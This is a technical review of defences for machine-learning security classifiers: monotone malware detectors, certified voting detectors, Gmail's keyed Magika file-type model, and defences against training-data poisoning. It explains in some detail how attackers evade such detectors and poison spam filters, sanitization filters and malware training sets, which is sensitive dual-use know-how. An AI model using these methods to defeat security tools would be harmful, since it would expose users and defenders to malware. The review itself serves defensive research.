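| Defence | AUC on unaltered files | Malware that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None, random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Adversarial training, random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Only features the attacks never lowered, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
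| Only features the attacks never lowered, monotone trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Learned monotone features, neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Adversarial training gave the best detection but was slightly less robust than dropping the fragile features. However, every defence learned from examples of known attacks, so the table provides little evidence of how any of them would handle a new kind of attack.

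Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any detector that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. A monotone detector therefore doesn't have to be less accurate than other robust detectors, but its developer has to find the right transformation.

### A less costly monotone detector

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, looked for such a transformation for Android apps. Their detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls, and processes them in four steps:

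1. A general-purpose text model turns each string into a list of numbers. This works for strings that first appear after training, which earlier detectors ignore.
2. A small neural network φ, trained on labelled apps, reduces each list to 200 values.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value that any string in the app produces.
4. A linear classifier with no negative weights adds up the 200 results.

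If S is the set of strings, the score is

f(S) = b + Σ wⱼ rⱼ(S), where rⱼ(S) is the largest φⱼ(s) over all strings s in S, and every wⱼ ≥ 0

Adding strings to a set can't lower its maximum, so it can't lower any rⱼ or the score. An ordinary neural network sums contributions instead. If one string contributes 3.0 and the attacker adds three that contribute −1.2 each, the sum drops to −0.6, but the maximum is still 3.0. Because taking the maximum keeps added strings from lowering the score, the network φ can have weights of either sign. Earlier monotone networks had to avoid negative weights in every layer, which restricted what they could learn.

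Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly with 400 new labels, and tested it on 30 months of later apps. The attacker could add up to 100 fragments of benign code to each malicious app. In the last two columns, the attacker altered every malicious app from the start of the monthly updates onward, and the altered apps could be among those labelled for retraining.

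| Detector | F1, no attack | White-box attack success | F1, retrained under attack | Attack success, retrained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |
| Same design, negative weights allowed in step 4 | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 9.1% | 80.7% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
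| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% | 55.4% |
| DeepDrebin, no negative weights | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so the attacks mainly confirm that the implementation matches the design. The F1 score is more informative, at 14.5 points above that of the best earlier monotone detector.

Herzog and colleagues describe this as state-of-the-art performance, but MalSets still scores 9.7 points below the same design without the constraint. That is a relative loss of 20.2%, smaller than the 37.2% loss for the boosted trees and the 64.9% loss for DeepDrebin. Without an attack, DRMD and one other existing detector also scored higher than MalSets.

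Some of the lost performance comes from malware whose features are a subset of a benign app's, because a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score. Such cases made up 32% of malware with the usual 10,000 features, but only 3% with all the strings. Reading every string may not require a text model, though. A version that looked up 100,000 known strings had a slightly higher F1 score, 40.5%, although its confidence was a less reliable guide to its errors.

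The study does not include a comparison with standard adversarial training, even though McFadden and colleagues had tested monthly adversarial training on the same collection of apps. The closest comparison is the test of retraining under attack, in which the unconstrained design came within 1.7 points of MalSets. When the attacker kept changing apps until they were unlikely to be selected for labelling, the gap grew to 8.1 points. A developer who also generated new attacks each month might do better than the unconstrained design did in either test.

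### Attacks that remove or disguise

Monotonicity guarantees nothing if the attacker can remove or disguise malicious content. Realistic attacks can make a feature disappear and lower the score by encrypting the text in an app's code or disguising its permission requests. Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model, and Incer and colleagues assume only that removing a feature is difficult, not impossible.

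*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) checked, for each malicious test file, whether the detector could be proven to withstand every permitted change. Monotone classifiers did best when the attacker could only insert content, but neural networks trained to withstand both insertions and deletions were more robust when the attacker could make any change.

### Certified detection

Such a proof for a particular file, called a certificate, guarantees that no change within a stated bound alters the file's label. Most certified detectors classify many partial or altered copies of a file and take a vote.

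*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a detector that cuts a file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. If it classifies 80 of 100 chunks as malicious, an attacker who overwrites 29 chunks can at most reduce the vote to 51 to 49, so the label is certain to stay the same. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes bytes at random before each vote, and its certificates cover a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted bytes.

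These certificates cover kinds of change that a monotone classifier does not, but only up to a limited size. Gimenez and colleagues consider small bounds a poor fit for malware because an altered program, unlike an altered picture, doesn't have to look the same to a person.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, vote on altered feature values instead of bytes. Their detector makes 50 copies of a Windows program's 2,381 EMBER features. In each copy it sets some groups of features to zero and adds random noise to some of the rest. It then classifies the copies and takes the majority label. The certified radius is

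R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a random copy gets the majority label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. In their example, 90 of 100 copies come out as malicious. At 99.9% confidence p is about 0.78, and with σ = 0.3 the radius is about 0.23. No change that moves the feature values by a total distance of less than 0.23 should alter the label.

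That is a very small distance. If a feature counts imported functions, importing one more raises it by 1, unless the developer has rescaled the features. Even if all 50 copies agree, the radius at this noise level stays below 0.3.

The proof also has a gap. The formula assumes random noise on every feature, because the noise blurs any small change the attacker makes. Giri and colleagues add noise to only about a tenth of the features they keep in each copy. In most copies, the classifier receives the exact value of a given feature, and a tiny change in that value could sharply change the output, so the proof does not establish the stated radius.

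The measured results are good but come from easy tests. On unaltered files, the voting detector was 99.81% accurate, compared with 99.75% for an ordinary detector. The researchers then rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's code but not its behaviour. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it and the voting detector 99.86%, which leaves almost nothing for a defence to improve. A large difference appeared only when the researchers also disturbed 40% of the feature groups at random, which cut detection to 84.14% for the ordinary detector and 99.60% for the voting detector. Random damage is much weaker than changes an attacker chooses, and the voting detector had trained on the same kind of damage. Giri and colleagues don't report what share of malware they could certify at any useful radius.

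### A secret key in Gmail

A defender can also keep secret the parts of a classifier that an attacker would need to copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests this defence on Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attachment. Gmail sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type, so if Magika misidentifies a malicious file, the file can go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it.

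Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so attackers had white-box access. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to mislead it about 90% of the time without breaking the file. The researchers worked with Gmail's engineers on a private version that would be hard to attack using the public one.

The first defence was to retrain the network from a different random starting point. Attacks computed on one copy and limited to 10 bytes then succeeded against another 35% of the time, down from 90%. But an attacker who trained several surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success rate. The same approach weakened three other defences: a different network design, a secret choice of which bytes to read, and training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's.

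Adversarial training made the network more robust to small changes but reduced its accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15 bytes. Attacks that went beyond the trained limit soon succeeded nearly every time. This was a fairly weak form of the method, however, because the researchers computed the training attacks on the public model, not on the private one as it learned. The private model therefore never trained on attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

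Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. Full encryption would turn similar files into unrelated strings of bytes, so the network could learn nothing from them. One round preserves enough of the pattern for the network to stay accurate, and takes less than a microsecond per file.

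The attacker may know all of this except the key. In the test, the attacker trained 512 surrogates with other keys and looked for changes that caused errors in all of them. Even this attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since enough random changes will also make the network misclassify its input.

The figure measures how often Magika misidentifies a file, not how often malware reaches an inbox, because Gmail has other filters. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Unlike a monotone classifier, the defence has no proven guarantee. An attacker who obtains the key, or can send the system a very large number of test files, may still get past it. Replacing a stolen key would require retraining the network, because it learns from bytes scrambled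 with that key.

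## How defences against poisoned training data differ

A secret key makes Gmail's classifier harder to attack with altered files, but it would not help if an attacker had supplied some of the classifier's training files. Adversarial training has the same limit, so developers who can't trust all their training examples need other defences.

| | Evasion and adversarial training | Data poisoning and its defences |
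|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | The item to classify | Some of the training examples, their labels or both |
| When | After training | Before training, and again before every retraining |
| What the defender can trust | The training examples and their labels | Usually only that most examples are sound |
| What the defence does | Adds altered malicious examples with correct labels | Finds and removes corrupt examples, or limits their influence |
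| What it guarantees | At best, low error on the training items against attacks the developer can compute | With voting, that a stated number of corrupt examples cannot change a given label; with most other methods, nothing firm |

Poisoned examples can have correct labels. A spam message labelled spam can still corrupt a filter if the attacker chose its words for that purpose.

### A dictionary attack on a spam filter

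Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, by poisoning its training data. They assumed the attacker can send mail that the victim will later train on, and that the victim labels all of it spam. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, either so the victim switches the filter off or so one particular message never arrives.

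SpamBayes gives each word a spam score, which before some smoothing is

score of w = (share of spam with w) / (share of spam with w + share of legitimate mail with w)

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "seminar" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. "Seminar" now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 50 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, starts with the same score but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore distorts the scores of rare words most, and these are often the names and technical terms that identify a person's real mail.

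The most effective practical dictionary in the tests was a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length would have exposed them.

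A focused attack needs fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid might send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Adding 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000 changed the label of 60% of the 20 target messages when the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target.

Both attacks work as adversarial training does, by making innocent words weaker signs of legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, however, the attacker picks the words and takes this much further than any developer would accept.

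### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, "reject on negative impact" (RONI), measures each message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training data. The developer draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their errors. After five trials, the developer discards the message if it harmed the filter much more than ordinary spam does.

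In a small experiment, RONI rejected every dictionary message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding a dictionary message to the training set reduced the number of correctly labelled legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap is clear but not wide, and with only 20 training messages, any single message has an unusually large effect.

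RONI failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, so it has little visible effect on existing mail.

Nelson and colleagues also tried recomputing the filter's thresholds after each retraining, because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all spam in its "unsure" category, even when only 1% of the training mail came from the attacker.

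### Fitting the model to the most consistent examples

Testing every example separately is slow, and it can miss examples that do harm only in combination. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) instead propose TRIM, which removes suspect examples while fitting the model. The method is for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. TRIM fits the model to a subset of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats.

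A single average, the simplest possible model, can show how TRIM works. Suppose five values are reported, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30, and an attacker supplied the last. Their ordinary average is 14. If TRIM is set to assume one bad value and happens to start with 9, 10, 11 and 30, the average of those four is 15. The four values closest to 15 are 9, 10, 10 and 11, which average 10. The same four are also closest to 10, so the procedure stops.

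In tests on health, loan and housing data, the strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by as much as 155.7. TRIM kept the error within 1% of its unpoisoned value. It did far better than RONI and standard statistical methods for handling outliers, which assume that bad values arise by accident.

TRIM needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, but developers who suspect poisoning rarely know this. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that TRIM's success depends heavily on the estimate. If it is too low, some poisoned data stays in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards sound data that the model needs.

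### Removing outliers, with a bound on the damage

The most common defence is sanitization, in which the developer removes unusual examples before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage an attacker could still do after sanitization. They studied linear classifiers and a filter that discards examples too far from the average of all examples with the same label.

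Suppose the attacker adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean examples. For any set of weights w, the worst average loss that the attacker can cause is at most about

(average loss of w on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of w on any example that the filter would accept)

If the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and the largest loss is 2, the bound is 0.11. If examples with a loss of 10 can pass the filter, the bound rises to 0.35. To find the weights that give the lowest bound, the developer alternates between finding the worst example that passes the filter and adjusting the weights. This closely resembles a retraining loop, except that the simulated attacker chooses training data.

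The bound relies on two approximations: that the clean training data represents future data well, and that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the classifier. Because computing the bound requires clean data, it helps a developer compare filters at the design stage but cannot certify a classifier already trained on suspect data.

The filter protected some datasets better than others. When the task was to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, no attack raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified limit on the error was 7%. For film reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has thousands of words that are only weakly related to the correct label, and an attacker can use them to build harmful examples that pass the filter.

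Those results assume that the defender knows the true average for each label. A real defender must estimate it from data that includes the poison, and the attacker can shift the estimate until harmful examples look normal. With 30% poison, the error on the handwritten digits rose to 40%. At 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that a classifier trained on the digits was safe.

The same three researchers soon found attacks that defeated this type of defence more generally. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five ways of detecting unusual examples. These stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried, but the new attacks, using just 3% poisoned data, raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%.

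Attackers can evade two kinds of filter for poisoned data. Some filters remove any example that lies far from its nearest neighbours, so the attacker places the poisoned examples close together so that they are each other's nearest neighbours. Other filters remove examples that the trained classifier fits badly. To evade these, the attacker first looks for weights that do well on the training data but badly on new data, then designs poison that leads training to those weights. The trained classifier fits the poison well, so the poison's loss is too low for the filter to detect it.

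This is a reason to be cautious about TRIM, which also discards the examples that fit worst, although Jagielski and colleagues built it for a different task. But Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. They also considered only automatic filters, and a person reading the poisoned emails might well have noticed something odd.

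### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also assume that some poisoned examples will get into the training data and limit their effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

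If n₁ models vote for the winning label and n₂ for the runner-up, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the result is

r = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

with 1 subtracted from the difference first if a tie would go to the runner-up.

Suppose 250 models vote on a file, 170 for malicious and 80 for benign, and a tie counts as benign. Then r = (170 − 80 − 1) / 2 = 44.5, which rounds down to 44. An attacker who adds 44 files to the training data can change at most 44 votes, leaving 126 for malicious and 124 for benign. A 45th file could produce a tie. Changing the label or content of an existing file counts as one removal and one addition, and may affect two parts, so the result is guaranteed to hold against only 22 such changes.

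The guarantee covers any kind of poison, including the attacks that broke sanitization, provided that few enough examples are involved. The drawback is that each model learns from a small part of the data. The table shows results on images. The last column gives the number of training examples that an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test images still labelled correctly.

| Task | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
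|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 examples) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209 examples) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Small photographs (50,000 examples) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

A model can learn to recognise digits from 20 or 50 examples, so the developer can split the training data into many parts. Photographs take more examples to learn, and splitting that data further lowered both accuracy and protection.

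To withstand the dictionary attack's 101 messages, a spam filter that uses voting would need at least 202 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, because voting can withstand at most one poisoned message for every two models. With 10,000 training messages, each model would learn from about 50, and the guarantee would hold for a message only if all 202 models labelled it correctly. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do much better than voting if the developer uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. The argument rests on an unproven conjecture, but if it is right, developers can get much stronger guarantees only by learning from less data.

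Levine and Feizi's defence worked much better against attackers who can change only labels. Each model can then study all the examples without their labels, and needs only its own share of the labels. On the photographs, accuracy rose to 89.02%, and the classifications of half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. Assuming that attackers can change only labels suits a developer who buys labels from an unreliable supplier, but not one who collects files from the public, because attackers can submit their own files.

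Voting gives no protection against evasion. The guarantee applies to one particular file, so if an attacker alters that file after training, the altered version is put to a new vote that the original guarantee doesn't cover. A developer who needs both kinds of protection could run a retraining loop within each part of the training data, since the guarantee allows any training method that always produces the same model from the same data. But each loop would have only a small share of the malware to learn from.

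### When adversarial training also resists poisoning

Adversarial training can itself counter one kind of poisoning, in which the attacker changes the content of many training examples slightly and leaves their labels correct. The aim is to make the classifier rely on faint patterns that will be absent from real data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that if the attacker moves each example by at most ε, then for any classifier f

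average loss of f on the original data ≤ worst-case loss of f on the poisoned data

where the worst case allows changes of up to ε to each example. The reason is simple. If the attacker moved an example by at most ε, the original is within ε of the poisoned version. Suppose the attacker lowers a feature from 0.6 to 0.2, and the developer trains for changes of up to 0.5. The classifier then has to label the example correctly for every value from −0.3 to 0.7, which includes 0.6.

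They tested this on small photographs from CIFAR-10 with six attacks. Ordinary training reached 94.62% accuracy on clean data but only 9.40% to 61.35% on poisoned data. Adversarial training reached 82.84% to 86.74% on the same poisoned data, about the same as the 85.18% it reached on clean data. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy by about nine points when the data is clean, but recovers most of the accuracy that ordinary training loses to poisoning.

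The protection depends on knowing roughly how far the attacker moved the examples. Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not undo the damage when it assumed changes that were too small, and slightly reduced accuracy when it assumed changes that were too large. The loss can be much larger on harder tasks. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that adversarial training on unpoisoned data cut one large image network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. Against the paper's own attack, the method helped but did not restore normal accuracy.

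Attackers can also design poison to defeat adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poison that cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy on attacked photographs from 51.7% to 0.57%. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the common view that a network is safe if the developer trains for changes at least as large as the attacker's. Their attack makes the features of differently labelled examples overlap, so the data become less useful whether or not the developer uses adversarial training. This doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues' proof that a classifier with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data will do well on the original data, because an attacker can arrange the data so that training never finds such a classifier.

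The proof covers only slight changes to existing training examples, and most poisoning of security classifiers takes other forms. A dictionary attack adds new messages, and other attacks give examples the wrong labels.

### Training on simulated poison

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues adapted adversarial training to two other kinds of poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one chosen item. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples so that the classifier later gives the attacker's chosen label to anything containing the pattern.

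Their method simulates the poisoner during training. For each small batch of examples:

1. Split the batch at random into examples to poison and examples to use as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the first group slightly, using a known poisoning attack, so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

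The difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the simulated attack alters some examples in order to change the labels of others.

The defence worked well against attacks that change every pixel slightly. The strongest attack on a network trained from scratch succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none with it, though each figure comes from only 20 trials. Against another attack, on a network whose last layer the developer retrained, the defence cut the success rate from 100% to 10% but lowered accuracy from 91.97% to 88.64%. Two methods that remove suspicious images stopped this second attack in every trial with almost no loss of accuracy, but the researchers had set both methods up using the exact number of poisoned images.

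Backdoor patches were harder to stop. The researchers planted a small square in 5% of the training images. Training on random noise patches cut the attack success rate from 70% to 30% when the square was a noisy checkerboard, but only from 80% to 66% when it was a browser logo. Training on patches copied from other images cut both rates to about 26%. Searching for the most damaging patch took six hours instead of about 20 minutes and hardly helped. As with evasion, the simulated attack had to resemble the real one, and making it stronger did not make up for a poor match.

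Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary adversarial training protects against backdoors. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which it made backdoors worse, while *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion. A detector hardened against evasion may therefore have no protection against backdoors.

### How retraining lets poison in

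In security, developers collect poisoned data themselves when they gather new items to keep up with drift, whereas image researchers usually have to imagine how it would reach the training data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that companies update threat detectors with files from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone, including an attacker, can upload files for many antivirus products to scan.

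Changing how the developer selects new training examples doesn't necessarily prevent poisoning. Nelson and colleagues consider three policies for a spam filter. If the owner retrains on all mail, the training data will include the attacker's messages. If people label the mail by hand, they will label the attack messages spam, as the attack requires. If the owner retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Active learning adds an analyst who can correct wrong labels, but an attacker can still try to produce files that the classifier is uncertain about, so that they are sent to the analyst.

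A retraining loop can also multiply a labelling error. If someone has planted a benign program under a malicious label, RAD will treat it as malware and may add another altered copy of it in every round. The classifier would then wrongly flag similar benign programs too, so developers should check the labels of the starting malware especially carefully before running the loop.

### The same altered malware with right and wrong labels

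In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026), Košťál and Jureček measured how much those labels matter. They ran five attack tools on public Windows malware and kept the most evasive version of each file. This produced 44,347 altered files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type, such as spyware. They then added some of these files to the training data of boosted-tree detectors.

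Their experiment models a common shortcut, in which a developer uses one detector to label new files for another. Altered malware that evades the first detector enters the second one's training data labelled as benign, so the attacker poisons the second detector without any further effort. The researchers varied the amount of altered malware from 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and the share of that malware with the wrong label from none to all.

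Without any altered malware in training, the detector for the family collection missed 26.1% of the altered test files. Adding correctly labelled altered malware, which is a single round of adversarial training, generally lowered the miss rate. But adding altered malware labelled as benign, in an amount equal to 0.5% of the training data, raised it to 92.8%. This is probably because the tools that altered the malware leave similar traces in many files, such as padding copied from benign programs, and the detector learned to associate those traces with benign files.

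The detector's F1 score on unaltered files was 99.6% before and after this poisoning. Across all 99 combinations the researchers tried on this collection, it never fell below 98.9%. A developer who tested only on unaltered files would have noticed nothing, and RONI would probably have missed the problem too, since it checks for extra errors on ordinary data. Detecting the poisoning requires a separate set of altered malware with labels the developer knows are correct.

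Adversarial training still helped when some labels were wrong. With a tenth of the altered files mislabelled, the family detector missed fewer altered files than before, but with a fifth mislabelled it missed clearly more. The detector for the type collection, which had initially missed far more (72.9%), still improved with a fifth mislabelled. The share of wrong labels at which adversarial training becomes poisoning therefore depends on the data, and a developer would have to measure it.

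Results from the family collection generalize less well than those from the type collection and may not carry over to a detector in real use. The family collection contains many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the altered files still worked, and one faulty tool put some duplicate and unaltered files into the poisoning experiment, though they expect these files had little effect.

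The hardening result needs more caution than the poisoning result. The five tools had made all the altered files before the detectors existed, using other classifiers as targets, and nobody ran new attacks against the retrained detectors. The drop in missed files therefore shows only that the detectors had learned to recognize these tools' output. An attacker who has poisoned a detector into labelling that output benign can keep using the same tools without adapting.
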